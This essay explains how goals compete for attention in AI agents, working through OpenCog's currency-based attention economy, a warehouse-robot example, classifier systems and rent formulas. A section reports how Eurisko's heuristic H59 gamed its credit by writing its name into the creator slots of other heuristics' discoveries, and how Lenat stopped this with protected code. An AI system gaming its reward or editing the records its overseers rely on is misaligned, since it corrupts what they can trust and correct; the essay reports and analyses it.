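# How goals monopolize, starve and thrash when they compete for attention

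## What does it mean for goals to compete for attention?

An AI agent with several goals has to divide its processing time and memory among them, which engineers call attention allocation or resource management. The problem is easiest to see in an agent that keeps a goal list, an explicit set of goals that can each gain or lose importance. Attention here means the processing time and fast memory that the system gives to a goal. Goals compete for it because computing time spent on one goal is not available to the others.

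Some designers settle the competition with a kind of money: a number, attached to each goal and often to each item in memory, that can be exchanged for attention. Items can earn this attentional currency, spend it and pass it on. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) develops the idea at length for CogPrime, Ben Goertzel's design for a general-purpose AI built on the open-source OpenCog software.

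### Why ration, and why with money

In *On Attention Mechanisms for AGI Architectures*, Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson (2012) argue that an agent has to ration its attention because any moderately complex environment produces far more information than it can process in real time. An agent that attends only to its current goals will miss unexpected events that bear on them, but watching too much for surprises will slow its progress on those goals. The right balance depends on the environment, and Helgason and colleagues conclude that the agent has to learn it from experience because a designer can hardly specify it in advance.

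In *Economic Attention Networks*, Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues start from Marcus Hutter's mathematical result that very simple programs could reach arbitrarily high intelligence given enormous computing power. On that view, the hard part of building an intelligent machine is coping with limited computing time and memory.

A central planner would need too much computation to work out the best use of every cycle. Goertzel and colleagues point out that predicting which allocation will best serve the goals is itself a difficult learning problem, and that a system which solved it accurately would spend nearly all its resources deciding what to attend to. *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) illustrates this with dynamic programming, a standard method for finding the best sequence of decisions. Each decision here moves a small quantity of importance from one memory item to another that is linked to it.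 Dynamic programming could find the best sequence of moves, but the computation would be "insanely expensive". OpenCog systems therefore spread importance along the links by a fairly simple rule, which gives a crude approximation with much less computation.

A fixed priority order takes even less computation. The designer ranks the goals once, and the agent always pursues the highest-ranked goal that needs action. This suits a machine whose goals keep the same relative urgency, but recharging a battery goes from unnecessary at 90 per cent charge to urgent at 5. The Humphrys Computing page on action selection describes the task as choosing among conflicting goals at run time, including when to interrupt one and when to divert to a passing opportunity. A designer who ranks the goals in advance can take little account of either.

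Helgason and colleagues raise a related complaint about NARS, a reasoning system in which tasks compete by an urgency value that decays over time. NARS sets the priorities of the goals it generates, but the developer has to set those of the original goals, which Helgason and colleagues consider a problem for autonomy. But a designer who cares most that a robot's brakes get tested may well prefer a priority that the system cannot revise.

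Economics offered a third way. Wellman, in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, criticises Allen Newell's principle that an agent will select an action if it knows the action leads to one of its goals. The principle does not cover how much to spend on a goal, or which of two goals deserves more, and Wellman objects that it leaves such matters to "rather ad hoc auxiliary principles". *Markets and Computation* argues from precedent: societies have had to coordinate action under limited knowledge and resources for millennia, and competition has tested many of the institutions they came up with. Its companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, adds that the price of using a piece of software has to reflect the real cost of that use, and that for prices to make economic sense some programs in the market must go without or wait. A goal may therefore wait too long even when the market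 is working as its designer intended.

Currency is useful to a designer of goal systems for two reasons. It comes in degrees, so a goal can matter a little more today than yesterday, and each transfer needs only local information, so no central planner has to work out the whole allocation. Unlike activation in an ordinary neural network, currency is also conserved. Ikle’ and colleagues stress that the total stays constant unless the controller deliberately inflates or deflates it, so anything one item gains must come from somewhere else.

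*Consciousness as a Functor* (2025) proposes modelling short-term memory as an economy in which unconscious processes produce information, pathways transport it, and locations in short-term memory bid for it. An earlier model ran the competition through a binary tree, like a knock-out tournament. The newer model uses a market instead because the competition can then proceed without a centre or a common clock.

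### One cycle in CogPrime

CogPrime keeps its knowledge and goals in one large network, as items called Atoms. Programs called MindAgents work on these Atoms by reasoning, learning and choosing actions. When Goertzel and colleagues write that a goal "issues" a promise or "transfers" money, they use this as shorthand for a MindAgent working on that goal and changing some numbers.

Every item has two balances, short-term importance (STI) and long-term importance (LTI). STI represents the probability that the item will be useful in the near future, and it governs how much processing the item gets now. LTI represents the probability that the item will be useful at some point in the foreseeable future, and it governs whether the item stays in memory. The book's example is an agent building towers out of blocks. Its knowledge of how to read biology papers should have low STI, but if the agent expects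 to do biology again, that knowledge should keep a fairly high LTI.

A goal splits its spending between short-term and long-term importance according to its time horizon. If processing now is worth 25 times as much to it as processing 20,000 cycles ahead, it should spend roughly 25 times as much on short-term importance as on long-term.

The items whose short-term importance is above a cut-off form the attentional focus and get most of the processing. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), which describes OpenCog's successor system, treats this set as the machine's working memory. The set changes constantly as the short-term importance of items rises and falls.

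The balances are only estimates of how useful each item will be. Goertzel and colleagues want the ranking of items by the money they hold to match, as closely as possible, the ranking by how useful they will actually be. They describe finding the conditions under which this will happen as an open mathematical problem. Even when every unit of money is accounted for, the wrong goals can hold it.

A cycle starts at the central bank, a fund of currency that the OpenCog server keeps. The system directly pays the top-level goals, which the book calls Ubergoals, and the size of each payment sets that goal's relative weight. The designer supplies these goals, such as staying alert and alive, learning new things and getting reward from teachers.

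The short-term importance of a top-level goal rises and falls with its urgency. For example, while an agent's surroundings supply enough novelty, its novelty goal has low short-term importance and the agent devotes no resources to seeking more. When the surroundings become monotonous, the goal's short-term importance rises and the agent begins to devote resources to it. Long-term importance, by contrast, can stay at the maximum for all top-level goals, which prevents the system from accidentally deleting them from memory, an event the book likens to suicide.

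A goal such as staying alive is too general to act on, so the agent reasons its way to subgoals, which are goals it pursues because it believes they help to achieve another. A goal funds its subgoals with promises. In CogPrime a promise is a "request for service", or RFS, and it obeys two rules:

- the holder may redeem the promise when it judges the time right, and the issuer must then transfer the stated sum;
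- the issuer may withdraw the promise at any time.

A subgoal can issue promises to its own subgoals in the same way. A goal can promise more money than it has if either of two subgoals would be enough. With 10 units, it may promise 10 to each; the first to redeem its promise gets the money, and the other promise lapses. If the goal needs both subgoals, it limits their combined promises to the money it has. The book's example is playing fetch, which requires getting the ball and then delivering it. A fetch goal with 10 units promises the two subgoals at most 10 in total, and neither can redeem its share without a check on what the other is claiming.

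Next, a MindAgent chooses what to run. It looks for goals that hold large promises and seem feasible, and for each one it picks the procedure that best balances estimated effort against probability of success. The procedure enters a pool of active procedures with a promise from its goal. Running part of the procedure costs real currency, which it gets by redeeming some of that promise and then pays to the system. When the procedure finishes, it returns any unused promises to the goal.

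When a MindAgent uses an item, it sends the item a signal called stimulus, which the system converts into a wage from the bank. Items also pay rent to the bank, and an equation sets higher rent for more important items. Items pass some of their currency to others that have tended to share the focus with them, so a useful memory also brings up related ones.

The book uses the goal of keeping up energy to show how promises flow. In its diagram, the central bank funds three top-level goals: maintaining appropriate energy, maintaining appropriate social interaction and seeking novelty. The energy goal promises currency to two subgoals, getting a battery and finding an electrical outlet. The lower levels contain steps the agent can carry out, such as remembering where it saw one or asking someone, and asking may first require finding someone to ask.

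So far, no real money has moved below the top-level goals. Suppose the agent searches its memory first. The search procedure redeems the promise it holds, the energy goal pays, and the memory items that supplied the answer earn wages. If the answer is a nearby outlet, the energy goal can withdraw what it promised for the battery.

### What was built

OpenCog's programmers built the currency, but the published record does not show that they built the whole cycle. In *Economic Attention Allocation*, on the project's tracker, the developer ferrouswheel lists a system of wages, rent and conserved importance as implemented. According to a wiki text that developers discussed on OpenCog's mailing list in 2008, the software tracked the importance of memory items, while the overall design called for tracking the importance of MindAgents as well. OpenCog's *CogPrime Overview* describes a design, "not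 all of which is implemented in the code".

Ikle’ and colleagues tested the currency as an associative memory, which recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy. They imprinted patterns on the network and then cued it with noisy versions. Goertzel and colleagues report that the network could store about as many patterns as a Hopfield network (a classic neural memory) of the same size, but only when the settings let each pattern fit inside the attentional focus. This is decent evidence that currency can hold a coherent set of items in focus, but not evidence about goals, since no goals bid against each other in these trials.

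The promises seem never to have been implemented. The book's chapter on them sets out rules but reports no experiments. OpenCog's old code included an action-selection component, OpenPsi, but OpenCog describes it as "a mashup of two unrelated ideas", a planning system and a model of human psychological states, in a description that mentions neither promises nor payments.

OpenCog's overview, current as of 2024, lists the older system's attention code among the abandoned and obsolete components, although developers still support the system's core, including the database that holds the Atoms. In 2023, the developers of its successor, Hyperon, were still planning to port the attention economy, and iCog Labs' *Economic Attention Networks (ECAN)* now re-implements it in Hyperon's own programming language. The port's description covers the two currencies and the links that guide them, but again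 not promises. In *Goals That Grow Back*, an essay from the time of the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel still calls Hyperon an attention economy, in which the processes that repair a damaged goal compete for resources with everything else the system is doing.

### A warehouse robot with 100 units

In an invented example, a warehouse robot has 100 units of currency and four goals: deliver parcels, map new aisles, service the battery and test the brakes. Each goal starts with 25 units. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that wages go straight to the goals and that the bank pays out everything it collects in the same cycle.

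In the first cycle, each goal pays 1 unit of rent, which leaves it with 24. The delivery goal then spends 8 units on planning and driving a route, and the battery goal spends 2 on a voltage reading. The bank pays out the 14 units it has collected as wages for useful work: 11 to the delivery goal for a parcel that arrived and 3 to the battery goal for the reading. The mapping and brake-testing goals earn no wages because they did no work.

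| Goal | Start | After rent | Spent | Wage | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | 25 | 24 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Map new aisles | 25 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Service the battery | 25 | 24 | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| Test the brakes | 25 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 96 | 10 | 14 | 100 |

The total is still 100, and after one cycle the differences are trivial. Over thousands of cycles they may not be. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues write that designers have to tune such an economy to avoid "obsessive-compulsiveness or scatter-brainedness", which is a fair description of two of the ways it can go wrong. An operator can watch for four failures in the robot's log:

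- Monopolization means that one goal holds so much currency that the others have little effect on what the robot does, and the log reveals it as a concentration of holdings, for instance 85 of the 100 units with parcel delivery.
- Starvation means that a goal stays on the list but waits indefinitely for attention, and the measurement to watch is the time since its last service.
- Thrashing means that the robot switches goals so often that the cost of switching uses up the time for work, which the log records as the share of time lost to switching.
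- Importance inflation means that importance values rise in general and become less able to tell goals apart, and its sign is growth in the total currency in circulation, here anything above 100.

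## How does one goal come to take most of the attention?

One goal can come to dominate an attention economy through a feedback loop. Goals spend currency on processing time, use that time to produce successes, and earn wages for the successes the system can observe. A goal that starts with slightly more currency than the others may therefore earn slightly more and begin the next cycle with a larger lead. Whether the lead keeps growing depends on how steeply wages rise with wealth.

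### A lead of four units

Suppose that a good morning leaves the warehouse robot's delivery goal with 28 units and the mapping, battery and brake-testing goals with 24 each. In every cycle, each goal now loses 10 per cent of its holdings in rent and running costs. The bank collects 10 units in this way and pays them all out as wages, in proportion to the square of each goal's holdings. A goal with x units therefore starts the next cycle with:

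0.9x + 10 × x² ÷ (the sum of the four squares)

In the first cycle, the delivery goal loses 2.80 units and gains 3.12, while each of the others loses 2.40 and gains 2.29. An operator would hardly notice the difference, and the log still looks fairly healthy ten cycles later.

| Cycle | Deliver parcels | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 22.2 |
| 20 | 49.8 | 16.7 |
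| 21 | 52.3 | 15.9 |
| 30 | 75.4 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 90.6 | 3.1 |

The delivery goal passes 50 units on cycle 21 and 90 on cycle 40. By then each rival is losing about 0.31 units a cycle and gaining about 0.01, so it cannot recover. The size of the original lead hardly matters, because a lead of 0.04 units would have grown to 4 in a little under 50 cycles, and the same sequence would have followed.

The square represents increasing returns. A robot that gets half the planning time it needs for a route delivers nothing, so doubling the time can more than double the number of parcels that arrive. Other work has diminishing returns. For example, a second voltage reading one minute after the first adds very little. We can represent both cases by changing the exponent. If wages are proportional to holdings (an exponent of 1), each goal earns back what it lost and the division stays at 28, 24, 24 and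 24. If wages follow the square root of holdings (an exponent of one half), the lead of 4 units halves in about 14 cycles and the division gradually evens out.

The general condition comes from following a small gap between two goals when all the goals are nearly equal. From one cycle to the next, the gap is multiplied by:

1 − (extra loss per extra unit held) + (extra wage per extra unit held)

In the robot's economy, each extra unit of wealth adds 0.1 to a goal's losses and 0.1 times the exponent to its wages. The gap between goals grows by 10 per cent a cycle when the exponent is 2, stays the same when it is 1, and shrinks by 5 per cent when it is one half. An equal division is stable only if losses rise faster with wealth than wages do. CogPrime charges more important items higher rent, which makes losses rise faster with wealth.

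With an exponent of 1, a goal can still take over if it earns slightly more than the others. Suppose all four goals start with 25 units, but parcel delivery earns 5 per cent more than the others for each unit it holds. It will pass 50 units after a little over 220 cycles and will eventually take nearly everything. With an exponent of one half, the advantage is limited: a goal that earns twice as much as its rivals from the same holdings settles at four times the holdings of each rival. A designer cannot tell from CogPrime's memory trials which exponent to expect.

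### When a goal should dominate

When a log shows one goal with 85 of the 100 units, the system may still be working correctly. If the robot's battery is at 4 per cent, the battery goal should have most of the attention, since an empty battery would stop the other three goals as well. The operator can check whether this dominance is justified by looking at the charge level instead of the currency. The dominance should also end when the charge is back to normal. In the economy with squared wages it would continue, because wages there depend on how much a goal holds and not on whether the work is still needed, so a real emergency could lead to a permanent monopoly.

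Dominance can also come from misassigned credit, when the system pays a goal for results that it did not produce. Suppose the mapping goal finds a short cut on Monday and the robot delivers twice as many parcels on Tuesday. If the system pays whichever goal was active when a parcel arrived, parcel delivery collects the whole reward and mapping gets nothing. The log will show a productive goal growing rich, much as it would if the goal had earned the money. (A subgoal can also grow rich because several goals fund it at once.)

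### Eurisko's credit-taking heuristic

Credit can go wrong more directly if an item can edit the record of who did what. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, met this problem in Eurisko, a program he conceived in 1976. Eurisko searched for new concepts in fields such as set theory and chip design, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stored each concept or heuristic as a unit, a record with named slots. One slot held the unit's worth, from 0 to 1000, and another, MyCreator, named the person or heuristic that had made it. When several heuristics applied to a task, Eurisko preferred the one with the highest worth, other things being equal.

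Worth usually followed results. For a war game about fleets of spaceships, Lenat gave the program a unit for energy guns and set its worth at 500. Many simulated battles showed that a fleet could buy enough armour to make its ships immune to these guns. Ships that carried them kept losing, and the unit's worth fell to 100. Eurisko separately rated how useful the unit had been to its own research. This rating fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and found little of interest.

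H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, quickly reached a worth of 999 by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first understand why it was doing so well. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) gives a slightly different version, in which the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots.

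In terms of the feedback model, H59 was collecting wages without doing any work. Lenat found this kind of manipulation hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually solved the problem with a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. In a goal economy, the code that records which goal earned a wage likewise has to be out of reach of the goals that receive it.

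The case is weaker evidence about monopolization itself. Lenat reports H59's rating but not how much processing time it took, and worth was only one of several things that decided which heuristic ran. Outsiders also had little way to check the story. According to the Eurisko page on LessWrong, a discussion site, neither the code nor technical specifications came out until Lenat's death in 2023. But Lenat had little reason to invent a bug in his own program, and the mechanism he describes is simple.

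### Rules that bid with their strength

Credit can go to the wrong items even when no item can edit the accounts. John Holland, the inventor of the genetic algorithm, built an economy of rules in which the wrong rules could build up a lot of credit even though the accounts were accurate. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes these programs, which learn by trial and error. A classifier is a rule of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Its condition is a string of the characters 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111.

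In the version that Holland published in 1980, each rule has a single balance called strength. Every rule whose condition matches the current situation makes a bid:

bid = β × specificity × strength

Here β is a constant between 0 and 1, and specificity is the fraction of the condition that is not #. The system then picks a winner at random, with chances in proportion to the bids. The winner's bid goes into a "bucket", and the rules that won on the previous step share the contents equally. A reward from outside goes to the rule that produced the last action. Holland called this scheme the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. It was meant to solve the problem of Monday's short cut. Over many repetitions, credit passes back along the chain to the rules that made a later success possible.

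Holland's system also used strength in a genetic algorithm, which regularly bred new rules from strong ones and tended to delete weak ones to make room. A rule that gained strength therefore had more influence over the next action and left more descendants.

The trouble came from overgeneral rules, whose conditions cover situations that need different actions. To see how such a rule can prosper, suppose the robot describes its surroundings with three digits: whether it is in an aisle, whether the aisle is narrow, and whether anything is in the way. Driving at full speed earns 1000 in a wide, clear aisle (100) and nothing in a narrow one (110), where the robot hits the shelves. Crawling through the narrow aisle earns 100. Now compare two rules:

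- "1#0: drive at full speed" is right in the wide aisle and wrong in the narrow one. If it acts equally often in both, its average reward is 500.
- "110: crawl" is always right, and its average reward is 100.

For simplicity, let each rule's strength equal its average reward and let β be 0.1. In the narrow aisle, the full-speed rule bids 0.1 × ⅔ × 500, or about 33, and the crawling rule bids 0.1 × 1 × 100, or 10. The robot will drive into the shelves about three times out of four. The full-speed rule loses its bid each time, but its rewards in the wide aisle make up for the loss. Meanwhile, the genetic algorithm is copying the full-speed rule and may well delete the crawling rule.

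The example depends on the two aisles giving different rewards. If crawling through the narrow aisle also earned 1000, the crawling rule would bid 100 and usually win. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, traces what he calls strong overgeneral rules to this kind of bias in the rewards, and considers them the "Achilles' heel" of systems that rank rules by strength. An earlier paper, *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (2001), set out the minimal conditions under which such rules survive and indicated what kinds of reward function avoid them. They are hard to avoid in practice because, as Kovacs notes, the value of acting varies greatly between situations in any non-trivial sequential task. His analysis is qualitative and uses an extremely simplified classifier system, so it explains how these rules arise better than it predicts how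 often they will.

Strength-based systems disappointed in practice. Bull reports that Holland's full system was somewhat complex, that researchers had difficulty getting the behaviour Holland had envisaged despite numerous modifications, and that interest waned. He also says that perhaps the most significant difference between this system and its predecessor was a weaker focus on accurate prediction. Holland's first classifier system, which he built with Judith Reitman in 1978, sharply marked down any rule that predicted more reward than it received. The bucket brigade instead rated rules by their average earnings, which relaxed the pressure on them to be consistently right. But the 1978 system had its own monopoly problem. Its genetic algorithm tended to fill the population with copies of a single rule, and Holland and Reitman kept a second kind of rule in the population only by breeding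 the rules for each of the two possible actions separately.

### Paying for accuracy

In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system that went back to accuracy. It still uses expected reward to choose an action, but a rule's fitness, which determines whether it gets to breed, depends only on how well it predicts the reward. A rule that correctly predicts a reward of zero can be as fit as one that correctly predicts 1000. Bull sets out the calculation, which XCS carries out for the rules that proposed the chosen action:

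1. It moves each rule's error estimate a little towards the size of its latest mistake, which is the difference between the actual and the predicted reward.
2. It moves the rule's prediction a little towards the actual reward.
3. It converts the error into an accuracy score. The score is 1 if the error ε is below a tolerance ε₀, and otherwise α(ε₀/ε)^ν, where α and ν are constants that set how harshly the system treats mistakes.
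4. It divides each rule's accuracy by the total for the group, and moves the rule's fitness towards the result.

In the robot's case, the full-speed rule predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time, since the reward is either 1000 or nothing. With a tolerance of 10, α at 0.1 and ν at 1, its accuracy is 0.002. XCS would also tend to keep a rule for the narrow aisle alone, "110: drive at full speed, expect 0", which is always right and so has an accuracy of 1. To estimate the reward for full speed in the narrow aisle, XCS averages the two rules' predictions, weighted by fitness, and gets about 1. The robot therefore crawls, because the predicted reward for crawling is 100.

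Wilson also made rules breed only with others that apply to the same situation, so success in wide aisles no longer lets a rule displace the specialists in narrow ones. According to Bull, XCS has solved several well-known test problems optimally and led to a revival of the field over the next two decades.

Overgeneral rules can still do well in XCS. Kovacs constructed such rules by making rewards more variable in some situations than in others. Where rewards vary a lot by chance, even a correct rule makes large errors, so an overgeneral rule can look accurate by comparison. Bull also cites work in which ZCS, a simpler strength-based system that Wilson published a year before XCS, did better than XCS on some noisy problems.

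Wilson's approach is attractive for a goal economy because it separates how much a goal can earn from how far the system should trust the goal's forecasts. CogPrime's two balances both estimate usefulness, so they do not make this separation. A designer could instead score the forecasts. If the delivery goal's request for 8 units came with a forecast of three parcels, the system would record how many arrived. This would expose a goal that won attention through inflated forecasts. It would not settle how much three parcels are worth compared with a brake test, because that depends on what the designer wants.

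### Do human goals compete in the same way?

In 2014 the psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh proposed the Selfish Goal model, in which each of a person's goals steers behaviour toward its own completion, sometimes against the person's interests. They compared the selection of goals to natural selection and argued that no central self has to choose between them.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2014), in *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward*, agrees that no central chooser is needed but objects that Huang and Bargh did not specify what goals compete for. Natural selection favours adaptive genes, and Huang and Bargh's main candidate for what favours some goals over others was priming, in which features of the surroundings activate a goal without the person noticing. Ainslie points out that they did not explain why some features prime goals more strongly than others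 when goals conflict. He proposes that goals compete for reward. He groups behaviours and thoughts into "interests", each based on a particular source of reward, and argues that an interest survives to the extent that it obtains reward in competition with the rest. As evidence that incentives matter more than suggestion, he observes that unhealthy habits respond poorly to hypnosis.

So far, the parallel with the robot is close. Both accounts have many goals, no central planner and one currency, and in both a goal persists because pursuing it has been rewarded. Ainslie's theory also has a counterpart to H59. People can generate some reward internally, for instance by imagining a success, and if they could do so freely, they might stop pursuing real ones. Ainslie suggests that the way people discount delayed rewards could prevent this.

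He assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward rises disproportionately as it comes within reach. In a simple version, a reward's present value is its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. For example, a person might choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes three days later. Ten days before the smaller one is due, the two are worth about 4.5 and 7.1, so the person prefers the larger one. On the day itself they are worth 50 and 25, so the preference reverses. The short-term interest takes over, then loses its advantage once the moment has passed.

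Ainslie's account differs from the robot model in that it includes no balance that an interest can save up and spend later. The robot's delivery goal keeps its 90 units and uses them to win the next cycle, but Ainslie describes reward as a process that selects whatever mental activity led to it. One interest's gain also need not come out of another's holdings. His theory therefore predicts recurring conflict, in which a person may resolve every morning to stop smoking and smoke every evening for years, whereas the feedback model with squared wages predicts a single permanent winner.

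Ainslie also describes how long-term interests can withstand temptation through what he calls intertemporal bargaining. If a person sees tonight's cigarette as a test case for all future evenings, the whole series of later rewards strengthens the long-term interest. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating over many rounds, although each could gain by cheating in any one of them. The robot's goals can't gain strength from later rewards in this way, because the wage formula uses only what each goal holds now.

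## Can rent and taxes stop a rich goal from getting richer?

A leading goal gets richer through its wages, so a designer can try to hold it back by charging it more. CogPrime's attention economy charges a rent that rises with importance. Ikle’ and colleagues published its equations in 2009, so we can calculate how much rent a rich item pays and whether that is enough to hold it back.

### The rent formula

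Once a cycle, the system updates the short-term importance of every item:

new importance = old importance − rent + wages

The rent depends on how the item compares with the richest one:

rent = R × max(0, ln(20s ÷ M) ÷ 2)

Here s is the item's holding, M is the highest recent holding of any item, and R is a base rate that the system adjusts. The natural logarithm is written ln, and "max(0, …)" stops the rent from going negative. (Ikle’ and colleagues print "log", but a different base would only rescale R.) Balances can fall below zero, and an item with a zero or negative balance pays no rent.

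The figures below are a calculation from the published formula, with M set at 100.

| Holding | Rent | Rent as a share of the holding, if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50R | 1.5% |
| 50 | 1.15R | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.35R | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

Rich items pay more in total but less per unit. The rate peaks at 3.7 per cent for an item with 13.6 units, and items with a twentieth of M or less pay nothing.

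The richest item holds M, so it always pays about 1.5R. A goal that grows from 25 units to 85 while in the lead therefore pays no more than before. The rent works against the leader only because its rivals pay less as they fall behind.

The system can adjust R in the middle of a cycle:

R = stimulus recently awarded × wage rate ÷ number of items recently in the focus

Stimulus is the signal that earns an item its wages. If the system has recently awarded 20 units of stimulus, with a wage rate of 0.5 and 10 items in the focus, then R is 1. The adjustment ties the rent to the wages the bank has been paying, which helps keep the amount of currency in circulation steady. An item that holds 37 per cent as much currency as the richest item pays exactly R.

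If the total still drifts from the middle of its target range, the system can levy a flat tax, taking an equal share of the discrepancy from each item. A tax of half a unit takes 0.6 per cent of the holding of a goal with 85 units and 10 per cent of the holding of a goal with 5. The gap between them stays at 80 units, so the flat tax controls the money supply without redistributing it.

Items also pass currency to one another along links. The link from A to B stores an estimate of the probability that B is in the focus when A is. To update the link, the system multiplies the two items' holdings, expressed as fractions of M, and the larger the product, the more weight it gives the latest cycle. The product is 1 for two items with the top holding and 0.01 for two items with a tenth of it. An item divides what it passes on according to the strength of its links, and a parameter caps the share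 of its balance it can give away.

In one version of the design, only items inside the focus spread their currency. In the other, any item may do so, with probability:

(tanh(shape × (s − b)) + 1) ÷ 2

In this formula, b is the boundary of the focus, and the shape parameter sets how sharply the probability rises around b. An item exactly at the boundary has a 50% chance of spreading.

Spreading takes currency from a rich item, but most of it goes to items that are often in the focus with that item. The warehouse robot's delivery goal would pass its currency to routes, maps and parcel records. The brake-testing goal would seldom be in the focus with them, so its links to them would be weak and it would receive little of the currency.

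### The rent in the robot's economy

Whether rent can restrain a leader depends on how wages respond to holdings. In the memory trials, wages did not depend directly on holdings. The wage formula splits one pool of currency equally among the items in the cue and a second pool of the same size equally among the rest. In a network of 100 items with 20 in the cue, each item in the cue therefore earns four times as much as each item outside it, whatever any of them holds.

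Ikle' and colleagues proposed a different arrangement for a reasoning agent. The program would choose each reasoning step with a probability proportional to the short-term importance of the items involved, then reward those items according to how useful the step had been. An item with twice the short-term importance would take part about twice as often. If all items were equally useful, it would also receive about twice the reward, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the feedback model.

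This rent can replace the 10 per cent charge in the four-goal economy. The bank again pays out as wages everything it collects, R is 1, and the delivery goal starts with 28 units against 24 for each of the others. If wages are proportional to holdings, the delivery goal's lead grows by about 4 per cent a cycle at first, and its holdings pass 50 units after about 60 cycles. They stop growing at about 85 units, when each of the other goals has about 5.

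| Wages rise with | Final holdings, 10 per cent charge | Final holdings, published rent |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of holdings | 25 for every goal | delivery 65.5, each rival 11.5 |
| holdings | delivery 28, each rival 24 | delivery 84.8, each rival 5.1 |
| the square of holdings | delivery nearly 100 | delivery 86.9, each rival 4.4 |

The published rent protects the rivals from ruin. Once a rival's holding is close to a twentieth of the leader's, it pays almost no rent, so a very small wage is enough to keep its holding at that level.

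The first row is more surprising, because the published rent does worse there than the simple charge. This is because the rent rises more slowly than wealth, and doubling a holding from 50 to 100 raises the rent by only 30 per cent. When the goals are nearly equal, the rent can close a gap between them only if the exponent on wages is below 1 ÷ ln 20, or about one third. Raising R does not help, since the bank returns the extra rent as extra wages and the economy reaches the same division sooner.

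This calculation leaves out spreading and assumes that all four goals are equally useful, so a real system could behave better or worse. But it shows that a charge can rise with wealth and still not be steep enough to stop a leader from getting richer.

### Welfare and a tax on surplus

Ikle’ and colleagues also designed a second variant of the economy, meant to bring every item's income into line with its outgoings. For each item, OUT is everything it pays in rent, tax and spreading during a cycle. IN is everything it receives from stimulus, from spreading and from a new payment called welfare. They take the size of the difference between IN and OUT, average it over all the items and call the result AVDIFF. Each cycle has three stages:

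1. The system collects rent. If this has raised AVDIFF, it pays roughly the amount of the increase to items in deficit, in proportion to their deficits, but never so much that an item moves into surplus. If the deficits are too small to absorb the money, it can cut the rent.
2. The system pays wages. If this has raised AVDIFF, it taxes items in surplus by roughly the amount of the increase, in proportion to their surpluses, but never so much that an item moves into deficit. If the surpluses are too small to supply the money, it can cut wages.
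3. The system lets items spread their currency one at a time. It picks them at random from those whose spreading would push AVDIFF back towards its level at the start of the stage.

In the robot's first cycle, for example, each goal started with 25 units. The delivery goal took in 11 units and paid out 9, for a surplus of 2. The mapping and brake-testing goals each paid 1 unit of rent and earned nothing, and the battery goal broke even. AVDIFF was therefore (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4, or 1. A surplus tax of 2 units on the delivery goal would fund 1 unit of welfare for each of the two goals in deficit. AVDIFF would then fall to zero, and every goal would end the cycle with 25 units.

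This looks fair because the goals started equal. Now suppose the delivery goal starts with 85 units and the others with 5 each, and all the payments are the same as before. The tax is still 2 units and each welfare payment is still 1 unit, so the goals end the cycle with 85, 5, 5 and 5. Both payments depend on how an item's balance has changed, not on its size. A perfectly balanced economy can therefore still be a monopoly, because the surplus tax stops the rich goal from getting richer but preserves its lead.

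Ikle' and colleagues did not think balance was always desirable. Two small parameters control how strongly the system moves towards it, and a designer can set both to zero.

A tax can shrink a goal's lead only if it falls on what the goal holds. In the economy with squared wages and a 10 per cent charge, the gap between nearly equal goals grew by 10 per cent a cycle. If the bank also takes 12 per cent of every goal's holdings and returns the money in four equal shares, the gap shrinks by about 2 per cent a cycle. A goal that starts with 85 units, when each rival has 5, falls to 65 in five cycles and below 50 in 19.

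*Attention Allocation*, a chapter of Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller's book on CogPrime (2014), considers letting the system's programs keep reserves of currency and suggests taxing the reserves to prevent hoarding. It does not extend the idea to goals.

A tax on holdings would take 12 per cent a cycle from the battery goal even when the robot's battery was nearly empty, just as it would from a goal that had become rich by accident. The designer could compensate by paying higher wages for urgent work, but this would require a measure of urgency that does not depend on currency. The charge level would work for the battery, but it is harder to think of an equally good measure for mapping.

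### What the convergence results cover

For the first variant, Ikle’ and colleagues proved that some settings of the tanh function make the economy converge to a fixed point, a set of values that further updates leave unchanged. Their proof combines the steps of an update into one function, which subtracts the rent from an item's importance, adds a constant wage, and applies tanh to the result. If the shape parameter is small enough, this function has a slope of less than 1, so each update moves any two starting values closer together. By the contraction mapping theorem, repeated updates then lead to a single value.

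The proof covers less than the theorem appears to. It follows one item with a constant wage, so it leaves out the loop in which a larger balance earns larger wages. It also treats the output of the tanh function as the item's next balance, although elsewhere in the design that output is a probability of spreading. Even a complete proof of convergence would show only that the economy settles down, which wouldn't rule out a monopoly, since the robot's economy settles down with one goal holding 85 units.

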